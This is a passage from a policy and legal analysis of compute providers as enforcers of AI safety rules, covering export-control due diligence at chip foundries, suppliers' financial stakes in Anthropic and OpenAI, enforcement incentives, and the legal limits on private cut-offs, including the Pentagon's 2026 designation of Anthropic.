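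The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). The accusation is political, but the export rules' broad definition of knowledge includes a similar legal concept. The public evidence does not show whether Nvidia deliberately avoided asking.

According to the Associated Press, Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese agent (2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*). The affair has already changed who supervises compliance at Nvidia. After Huang resigned, the board created an export control committee and made the company's trade compliance team report to it (Bonifacic, 2026,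 *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*).

The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of export compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). A new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board. Without the direct line to the board, the officer would find it hard to question a sale that the chief executive wanted.

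Compulsory tracking should make ignorance a weaker defence. Nvidia's servers help measure a chip's location, so the company could hardly say it could not have known that a tracked chip had moved.

### What a foundry has to check

In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC inside. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US export rules. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. Lennart Heim later estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of this design.

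A foundry needs the complete layout of a chip to make it, so TSMC could have seen that this one was suitable for AI, but the layout did not show who would end up with the chip. As in the Shenzhen University case, an outsider found the problem first.

BIS responded in January 2025 with a due-diligence rule for foundries. The rule makes the foundry start from suspicion:

1. The foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a process of 16 nanometres or below is an AI chip for data centres, which needs a licence for many destinations, including China.
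2. The presumption does not apply if BIS has approved the designer. It also does not apply to certain designers from Taiwan and other trusted places that submit details for vetting. The designer must state what the chip can do.
3. For other designers, the foundry can overcome the presumption by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If another company packages the chip, BIS must have approved that company, and it must confirm the count.
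4. The foundry reports to BIS on its sales to designers that have been vetted but not yet approved.

The transistor count separates most consumer chips from AI chips fairly well. Apple's A17 Pro phone processor has 19 billion transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. The rule counts all transistors in the finished package because a company can join several small pieces of silicon into one powerful processor, as Huawei does.

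In November 2026 BIS tightened the rule as part of its package on remote access. Morrison Foerster explains that foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption for some designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A low transistor count will therefore no longer be enough to overcome the presumption for those designers' chips.

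The presumption is a good model for other compute owners because it replaces a vague duty to notice suspicious customers with facts that a foundry can check. But it would not work as a safety check on developers, because TSMC sells to chip designers and does not deal with most of the companies that train models on the chips.

A foundry could enforce a hardware requirement by refusing to make AI chips that lack a built-in licence check. This would cover the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as well as Nvidia's. But it would affect only future chips, and Huawei could avoid it by using SMIC, a Chinese foundry that already makes its processors.

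## Equity stakes and revenue dependence

When Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, TSMC, Nvidia and five other suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock alongside the offering, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). These companies make, sell or rent out the chips that Anthropic depends on. If they had to withhold chips or computing power to enforce a safety rule, they would be acting against a customer whose growth raises both their sales and the value of their Anthropic shares.

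### Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon and Google have the largest stakes in Anthropic. According to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amazon's stake is 14.6%, worth $161 billion at the offer price, and Google's is 13.4%, worth $147 billion. Amazon also has notes, a kind of loan that it can exchange for shares. If it exchanged them all, it would own 23.6%, worth about $289 billion.

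OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so less is known about its owners. Microsoft held about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, though later share sales have probably reduced its stake. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, most of it conditional, and $30 billion from Nvidia. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) identifies which of Anthropic's investors also compete with it.

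| Compute owner | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | Sells competing models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | $50 billion announced, partly conditional | 14.6%, or 23.6% with all its notes | Yes |
| Google | None disclosed | 13.4% | Yes |
| Nvidia | $30 billion announced | $10 billion of shares at the IPO | Not at the frontier |

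The suppliers' shares in Anthropic generally carry no vote, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. That limits Amazon's and Google's influence over Anthropic, but they still lose money when its share price falls, and this conflict of interest is the one that matters for enforcement.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment at the time. The staff found that developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, and that the cloud companies got rights to a share of revenue, to consultation and to some confidential information. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers. By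 November 2026, Amazon's and Google's total investment in Anthropic alone had reached about $51 billion, according to Lichtenberg.

The FTC's staff were concerned with competition, but their findings also bear on safety. A provider can more easily discipline a developer that can't easily leave, and inside information helps the provider monitor the developer. The investment that gives the provider these powers also gives it a reason not to use them. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the FTC's chair, said in November 2026 that the Anthropic stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, according to Lichtenberg.

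These ties can be hard for outsiders to trace. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which are identified by name in both. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to its customer Anthropic as "a private company".

### Rent, fees and order backlogs

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of signed AI compute contracts counted in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), though that total includes maximum amounts that the customers may never spend. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum commitments that Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the machines: $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033.

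A cloud company's backlog is the value of services customers have ordered but not yet received. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of Amazon's $578 billion cloud backlog. AIStockWire puts Amazon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI together at $248 billion, which would be 43% of that backlog. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. AIStockWire lists roughly $300 billion in AI contracts for Oracle, all from OpenAI.

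Current revenue is less concentrated, at least for the hyperscalers. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion from July to September 2026, about 11% of its revenue, as Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports. Cape Fear Advisors divided Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each supplier by that supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
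| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Nscale | About 2,300% |

Amazon could go a few months without Anthropic's rent without much difficulty, but SpaceX could not. Nscale, a young cloud company, depends on the contract for its future.

The hyperscalers also earn a fee when customers buy Anthropic's models through their cloud accounts. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. A provider that took Anthropic's models offline would therefore lose fees as well as rent.

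Some suppliers also finance Anthropic on terms that reward growth. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more in instalments, each released when Anthropic reaches a milestone for compute capacity, and part of Google's promised funding depends on revenue targets (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes instead of rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so it would put its own loan at risk if it helped to stop Anthropic's work.

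Outside lenders have a similar interest. In June 2026 a group including Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom sought about $35 billion of debt to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) points out that a slowdown could disrupt repayment of such loans. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* adds that if a data centre's owner defaults, its lenders can influence whether services there keep running. A provider deciding whether to suspend Anthropic might therefore face objections from its lenders as well as from Anthropic.

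### When enforcement pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a penalty deters according to its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it. By the same reasoning, a compute owner that cares only about money will act against a customer when:

p × F + R > M + E + W

The left side is the expected cost of being lax:

- p is the chance that the regulator discovers the owner's failure to act;
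- F is the fine;
- R is the expected damage to the owner's reputation.

The right side is the expected cost of acting:

- M is the profit the owner loses by refusing service;
- E is the fall in the value of its shares in the customer;
- W is the expected bill if a court finds the refusal wrongful.

At SpaceX's original price of $1.25 billion a month, a 90-day suspension would mean forgoing $3.75 billion in revenue. If all of this is profit, the regulator would detect laxity 20% of the time, and R, E and W are zero, the fine must exceed $3.75 billion ÷ 0.2, or $18.75 billion.

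Only part of the rent is profit. Soon after the announcement, before SpaceX had disclosed the price, an analyst told Roytburg that SpaceX would make more than $2.5 billion of cash profit on yearly revenue of $3 billion to $4 billion, a margin of roughly 63% to 83%. The margin is high because SpaceX had already paid for the data centre, so its remaining costs were mainly electricity and staff. Roytburg also cites margins of 30% or more at the big cloud companies. For a short suspension, the analyst's higher margin is the better guide, because SpaceX would save on electricity but could not recover the cost of its chips.

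The rent has also gone up. According to Zinner, the rent in Anthropic's October filing is about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026.

| Profit margin | Profit lost in 90 days at $1.25 billion a month | Fine needed | Profit lost in 90 days at $3.1 billion a month | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.75 billion | $18.75 billion | $9.3 billion | $46.5 billion |
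| 70% | $2.6 billion | $13.1 billion | $6.5 billion | $32.6 billion |
| 30% | $1.1 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion | $14.0 billion |

Even TD Bank's $3 billion in penalties are far below every figure in the "fine needed" columns. At the new rent and a 70% margin, a fine of that size would be too small even if detection were certain.

The required fine could be much lower if SpaceX rented the capacity to someone else, which it has said it could easily do, or if the suspension were narrower. If SpaceX found a new tenant after one month at the same price, both its loss and the required fine would fall by two-thirds. If the rule required it to stop only a training run that used a tenth of Anthropic's rented chips, both would fall by 90%.

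### Adding shares and contract risk

Amazon's stake in Anthropic matters far more to it financially than Anthropic's payments for computing. Anthropic's minimum commitment is about $11 billion a year, so a 90-day suspension would put at most $2.75 billion of revenue at stake. If the suspension also cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $29 billion, counting its notes as shares. With a 20% chance of detection, a fine would have to be about $145 billion to offset that loss alone.

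The 10% is an assumption, and Amazon would still suffer some of the loss if the violation became public another way. But the loss would be very visible to Amazon's executives. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's accounts for January to September 2026 include a gain of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, so a fall in Anthropic's value could turn a reported gain into a loss.

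Wrongly refusing service could also be expensive for a supplier. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic can end its minimum commitment to Amazon, Google or Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem. An unjustified suspension might count as such a breach. If Amazon thought there was a 10% chance of losing a $110 billion contract with a 30% margin, its expected loss would be $3.3 billion. It could probably reduce that risk by restoring service promptly, and it could sell the capacity to others while chips are scarce. Still, a cautious lawyer at Amazon would want a regulator's order before the company suspended service.

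### Enforcing too hard against a rival

An owner with its own AI models can gain from its customer's troubles, because some of the customer's users might switch to those models. The inequality has so far left out this gain. Adding it to the left side makes refusal more attractive, whether or not the customer has done anything unsafe.

Whether Google would gain from a suspension depends on how many of Anthropic's users would switch to Gemini, Google's own model. If a suspension cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion, Google would lose about $13 billion through its stake. Before counting lost rent, it would gain overall if more than 13.4% of the $100 billion moved to Gemini. SpaceX does not appear to own Anthropic shares, so any value that moved to its model, Grok, would be a gain.

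SpaceX's incentives could also reverse during the contract. In May 2026 it had more chips than Grok could use, and the analyst quoted by Roytburg said Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth sitting idle. This gave SpaceX a reason to be lenient with Anthropic. If Grok later needs the chips, SpaceX will lose much less by taking them back, and it could justify doing so by citing the right to reclaim the compute that Musk has publicly claimed, which would sound better than citing competition. According to The Next Web, Musk has said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, requested the short initial term.

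Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested", and may learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete. Anthropic has also been the supplier in such a dispute. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its models with only a few days' notice. Anthropic did not claim a safety reason, but a supplier in its position could have found one under a vague safety rule.

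Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and its own models are less important, so the bigger danger is probably that it will enforce safety requirements too leniently. SpaceX seems at least as likely to enforce them too strictly as too leniently.

### When the cloud division polices its own AI division

Heim and colleagues would make whoever controls the machines responsible for enforcement, even when a company supplies its own computing power. A manager at Google Cloud would then have to ask Google DeepMind for its safety certificate and stop the training run if DeepMind had none.

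Google Cloud has less incentive to enforce safety requirements against DeepMind than against Anthropic. DeepMind's rent is only a transfer between two Alphabet divisions, so the real loss from enforcement is whatever the new model would have earned. Alphabet's shareholders would bear all of that loss, compared with 13.4% of a loss at Anthropic. Detection is also less likely because the records stay inside one company and no outside customer can complain of unequal treatment. DeepMind would not sue Google Cloud, which removes one reason for leniency, but it could take its objections to the chief executive who oversees both divisions.

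SpaceX would have a conflict of interest in enforcing safety requirements at Colossus II. It said in its May prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 there while offering capacity to outside customers. SpaceX would have to apply the same rule to Anthropic and to itself, and it would have an interest in being stricter with Anthropic.

### Why owners might enforce anyway

Investors also lose money in a disaster. If an accident made Anthropic worthless, Amazon would lose about $289 billion. A suspension that cost Amazon $29 billion in share value would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of such an accident by more than ten percentage points. Investors have this incentive even without a regulator, and it grows with the size of their stake.

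But ten percentage points is a very high level of danger, and most people would want a provider to act at a much lower one. Amazon would also count only its own losses. The accident might cost everyone else trillions of dollars, but Amazon would leave that out of its calculation unless a law made it pay part of it.

Owning shares in both leading developers reduces a company's conflict of interest in disciplining either one. If Amazon suspended Anthropic, many users would probably move to OpenAI, in which Amazon also has an interest. Microsoft and Nvidia are in the same position. But a company that owns part of both has more reason to resist a rule that slows the whole industry, because no other investment would make up the loss.

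Large owners also have to consider their other customers. Amazon rents computing power to OpenAI, which would have good reason to complain if Amazon let Anthropic skip a required test. If Google used a safety rule to hurt Anthropic, other AI companies would hesitate to build on Google's cloud. Hyperscalers want thousands of customers, so a reputation for fairness is probably more valuable to them than to SpaceX, which has few.

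This protection is weaker when customers cannot leave. Anthropic has to keep paying Google and Amazon for years, and scarce capacity would make it hard to move even if its contracts allowed that. Reputation can also discourage enforcement, because a provider known for being strict might lose developers to a more lenient one.

### Reducing the conflict

A clear legal duty would help most, mainly because it makes failure to comply easy to detect. A regulator may never learn that a provider ignored vague signs of danger, but if it orders a provider to stop a training run, it will soon know whether the provider complied. With detection almost certain, the fine in the first SpaceX example needs to exceed only $3.75 billion instead of $18.75 billion. Immunity for obeying an order would bring W close to zero.

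A duty to obey orders does not stop a provider from enforcing too strictly, so the law should also limit when a provider can refuse service without an order. It could require a provider that sells competing models to get the regulator's agreement before suspending a rival on safety grounds, except in an emergency.

The law could also require customers to keep paying their provider during a suspension for their own violations, so that the provider would lose almost no revenue. Anthropic must already, with some exceptions, make up the difference if it spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon. The law should cover only suspensions that a regulator has ordered, because otherwise SpaceX could stop a rival's work and still collect the rent.

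Fines set as a percentage of total revenue would deter the diversified companies that depend least on Anthropic but have little effect on SpaceX, which depends on it most. The EU's data protection law, for example, caps fines at 4% of worldwide revenue for large companies. By Cape Fear Advisors' ratios, 4% of Amazon's revenue equals more than two and a half years of Anthropic's minimum payments, while 4% of SpaceX's equals only about 23 days of Anthropic's payments. Fines set as a multiple of the revenue from the customer in question would work better. If the chance of detection were 20%, a fine of five times the revenue earned during the violation would offset the lost rent at any margin. It still would not offset Amazon's possible loss on its shares, and very large fines would push providers to refuse any customer who looked doubtful.

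Banning providers from owning shares in the developers they police would address that loss. The FRONTIER Act would ban financial interests between developers and their auditors, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would all fail that test. But Amazon and Google would have to sell Anthropic shares worth more than $300 billion, and they would still depend on revenue from renting it computing capacity. It is more practical to have independent assessors judge whether developers comply and to limit the provider's role to cutting off access.

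A separate compliance unit is a cheaper option. In 2003 American regulators reached a $1.4 billion settlement with ten investment banks whose analysts had praised the shares of companies that the banks wanted as clients. The banks had to separate their analysts from their bankers and stop basing analysts' pay on banking business. Staff who check AI developers could likewise report to the board, with pay that does not depend on cloud sales or the success of the company's own models. At Google, this would work well for keeping Anthropic's secrets from the Gemini team, but less well for stopping a DeepMind training run, because the board and the rest of the company serve the same shareholders.

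Compulsory insurance would involve an insurer, which does not profit from the training run. It would also compensate victims when the provider could not pay, a real possibility for a company like Nscale. But insurers have almost no record of AI disasters to price from, and premiums would have only a small effect on large decisions. If enforcement cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%, the fair premium would fall by $50 million. That might persuade a provider to check certificates, but not to give up $2.6 billion of profit by suspending its largest customer.

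The nuclear industry has a stronger version of this arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, American reactor operators buy private insurance and must also contribute if another operator's accident costs more than that operator's insurance covers. Each therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A similar pool would give Microsoft a reason to object if SpaceX ignored a missing certificate. The pool would work better if its members owned no shares in the developer concerned, but few of Anthropic's large suppliers still meet that condition.

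## Private power and public accountability

Amazon may be lenient with Anthropic because it owns shares in the company, and SpaceX may be harsh because it competes with Anthropic. But even a provider with neither conflict would have a power over AI development that no public body gave it. Federal law usually requires a US agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking the licence, but a cloud company that switches off a customer's machines owes the customer little beyond what their contract promises.

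### The objection to private enforcers

*The New Gatekeepers*, by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, found that American regulators increasingly make large companies police other companies. Facebook has to monitor app developers' privacy practices, for example, and banks have to check the call centres they hire for deceptive sales. Van Loo thought this could help understaffed agencies, but warned that a badly designed scheme would create a large area of unaccountable authority.

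A cloud company can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services suspended Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, with little more than a day's notice. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service, partly because the contract seemed to allow immediate suspension. Parler was offline for about five weeks.

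Amazon had a serious reason, but some people in the industry are uneasy about having this power at all. In 2017 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, dropped a neo-Nazi site and then told his staff that "no one should have that power". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that other speakers would soon face the same treatment. Infrastructure companies also have imprecise control over content. Facebook can delete one post, but a web host can often only take down the whole site. Similarly, a compute provider can usually act only against a whole account.

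The objection is in one respect stronger for AI than for websites, because Parler eventually found a smaller host, but few companies can host a frontier training run. If those companies all applied the same rules about which customers to accept, they would in effect decide who may build the most capable AI. Experts also disagree about which models are dangerous, so a provider could refuse a developer because of a theory that many experts reject. The provider would not have to give reasons or hear the developer's side, and the developer would have nowhere to appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably protect themselves because they have several suppliers and good lawyers, but a university group or a small start-up could not.

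### How a refusal can escape the law

The US Constitution mostly restricts governments, not companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company cut off a customer over unpaid bills, and she claimed a constitutional right to notice and a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against her, even though the state regulated the company heavily. Four years later, in *Memphis Light v. Craft*, the Court held that a city-owned utility did owe its customers notice and a way to dispute their bills. A cloud company is private and much less regulated than Metropolitan Edison, so a developer that sued it on constitutional grounds would almost certainly lose.

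Under what lawyers call the state action doctrine, a company's decision counts as the government's in a few situations, mainly when the government compels it or takes part in it. *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) concerned nursing homes that moved patients to cheaper care, after which the state cut the patients' benefits. The Court found no state action because the decisions rested on doctors' judgement, under professional standards that the state had not set. A provider that judged for itself whether a developer was safe would probably be in the same position. (Search law is somewhat quicker to treat a company as the government's agent.)

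Officials also may not use a company to suppress speech that they could not suppress themselves. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission told distributors that certain books were unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A distributor withdrew the books, and the Supreme Court called this censorship although the commission had banned nothing. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to New York's chief financial regulator, who had allegedly offered to overlook insurers' violations if they stopped dealing with the gun lobby. To distinguish coercion from persuasion, courts consider:

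- the official's tone;
- the official's power over the company;
- whether the company understood the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned consequences.

These cases would give a developer limited help. An appeals court later held that the New York regulator was immune from damages because the law had been unclear when she acted. Pressure is also hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected the case because the plaintiffs could not trace the removals to the officials, since the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. A developer that lost its compute the day after an official's phone call would have better evidence. But if the official had complained about a missed safety test rather than the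 developer's opinions, there might be no speech for the First Amendment to protect.

Congress could create a different problem by giving providers too much power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. It objected particularly to giving companies power over their competitors. A statute that required Google and SpaceX to decide which rival developers were safe would have the same defect. A private body may help to regulate if a public agency supervises it and makes the final decisions.

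A federal appeals court applied this rule in 2024 to FINRA, the model for Demis Hassabis's proposed AI watchdog. FINRA wanted to expel Alpine Securities from the brokerage business. The court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that the expulsion could not take effect before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed it, because Alpine would probably go out of business in the meantime. A developer that lost all its compute under a similar law could make the same argument.

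The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets companies ask a court to overturn a federal agency's decision if it is unlawful or has no reasonable basis. The Act does not cover the agency's contractors or suppliers, so whether a developer can use it to challenge a decision depends on who made the decision.

| How the cut-off happens | Constitutional claim | Claim that Congress delegated too much | Administrative review |
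|---|---|---|---|
| The provider decides alone | None | None | None |
| An official quietly asks the provider to act | Possible if the official made threats, usually over speech | None | Only if the request amounts to a final decision |
| A law tells providers to refuse developers they consider unsafe | Possible | Strong | Of an agency's rules, but not of the provider's judgement |
| A regulator orders the provider to stop | Yes, against the regulator | Weak | Yes |

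None of these doctrines applies to a provider that acts alone. The developer can still sue for breach of contract, or under antitrust law if several providers acted together, but Amazon's standard contract would leave it few grounds for a contract claim. The law also gives officials the wrong incentive, because an official who wants to stop a developer faces fewer legal obstacles when making a private request than when issuing a formal order.

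### Operation Choke Point and fair banking

Banks have already experienced this kind of informal pressure. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas, and in January 2014 a small bank called Four Oaks agreed to pay $1.2 million. Meanwhile, regulators were warning banks about customers who might damage the banks' reputations. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, had published a list of high-risk merchants that included lawful businesses, such as gun dealers and payday lenders, alongside Ponzi schemes.

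Some banks closed payday lenders' accounts, and the lenders couldn't easily tell whether a regulator had demanded it or the bank was reducing its own risk. The lenders sued federal bank regulators in 2014. A court dismissed their claims under the Administrative Procedure Act but let a constitutional claim continue, and the FDIC settled in 2019. The FDIC's inspector general had found that the agency played only a minor part in the Justice Department's Operation Choke Point. How many closures the government caused is therefore still unclear, and this uncertainty is a large part of the problem with informal pressure. The case also took five years, too long to help a developer in the middle of a training run.

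In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on fair banking that told regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had dropped customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. Banks were to base decisions about customers on an individual, objective assessment of risk. This would be a good principle for compute providers too, because a provider allowed to refuse any developer with a bad reputation could refuse almost anyone.

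But the order relies on the same kind of pressure as Operation Choke Point, except that regulators now threaten banks for dropping customers. A compute provider could likewise face one administration that wants it to cut off a controversial developer and another that punishes it for doing so. A written rule would protect the provider as well as its customers.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

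In 2026 the US government told Anthropic's compute suppliers to stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon used Anthropic's model, Claude, and wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop those too. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

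Anthropic refused to give up its safeguards, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google are military contractors, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told Lawfare that a literal reading would be a death sentence for Anthropic because it would lose its compute. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought Nvidia, Amazon and Google would also have to sell their Anthropic shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026). Hegseth's order would have made compute providers cut off a developer for insisting on its own safeguards, whereas advocates of compute enforcement want them to cut off developers that lack safeguards.

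The formal designation that followed in March was narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Google and Amazon also kept Claude available to customers for non-defence work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. But more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

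Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. A federal judge in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in August. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling.

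| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | The risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | The risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to stop it working |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No, because an open dispute over contract terms is not sabotage | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had notice first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
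| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, Anthropic's public criticism | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to because they apply different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with how the California court had interpreted the narrower one. But the courts disagree about whether Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. The strongest evidence for the California court's view is a memorandum in which the Pentagon said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was being hostile in the press. The evidence against it is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and Hegseth acted only when it refused his terms.

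Early predictions that the designation would fail in court were partly right. In March, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) dismissed it as political theatre. But the D.C. Circuit took the Pentagon's concern seriously, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could make it refuse tasks that the Pentagon considers lawful. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same treatment. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that it will agree.

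Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity did much worse in court. The government conceded that no statute authorised it, and argued that his post therefore had no legal effect. The California court disagreed, because Hegseth had presented the ban as final and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it. This part of the ruling matters most for compute, because it means an official can't avoid judicial review by announcing a cut-off on social media instead of following the proper procedure. But Hegseth made his demand in public, and a court can't review a private demand it doesn't know about.

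The injunction came 27 days after Hegseth's post, which is quick by legal standards but would have been far too slow if Amazon and Google had obeyed him immediately. Anthropic could have lost most of its compute for that time. Leaving the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples idle for 27 days would waste about $130 million. A complete shutdown of Anthropic's services for as long would cost it about $5 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate.

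### Customers outside the United States

Foreign developers have less protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. If an American official pressed Amazon to drop a French developer for its opinions, the developer could not rely on *Vullo*.

When the Commerce Department proposed its customer checks in 2024, Allison and Triolo expected allied governments to worry that Washington could order a hyperscaler to cut off their companies without clear criteria. French AI experts had already warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could slow AI development elsewhere. After the Anthropic designation, the Council on Foreign Relations argued that trust in American technology depends on companies being free from government influence.

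A company can also cut off a foreign customer when neither its own government nor the customer's requires it. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days. Nayara sued in Delhi, pointing out that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and Microsoft soon restored the services. The case ended quickly because Nayara could sue in its own country and Microsoft has a large business there. A developer in a small country might have neither advantage.

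Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services. That would help a European developer if Washington ordered a cut-off, but not if Microsoft made the decision itself. For allied countries, it would be better if the developer's own government issued the safety certificate and had to be consulted before a cut-off. The United States would probably insist on an exception for emergencies.

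### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is a rule set by law that leaves the provider little to decide. For example, the law could tell providers to refuse any developer without a valid certificate, rather than to refuse "unsafe developers". The 2024 proposal did not meet this standard because, as Lu notes, it did not say who would judge a model's capabilities or how. The Anthropic cases also show how much a definition can matter, since the government lost under a statute about sabotage by an adversary and won under one about manipulation by any person. A compute statute should list the permitted grounds for a cut-off and exclude disputes over what a developer will sell to the government.

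Requiring a regulator's order before termination would close most of the gap in the law. The developer could then sue the regulator under the Administrative Procedure Act and the Constitution. The regulator should also be independent of any government department that buys AI. The official who wrote the Pentagon's four-page risk assessment of Anthropic was also negotiating the company's contract, although the Pentagon's rules assigned the assessment to its intelligence chief.

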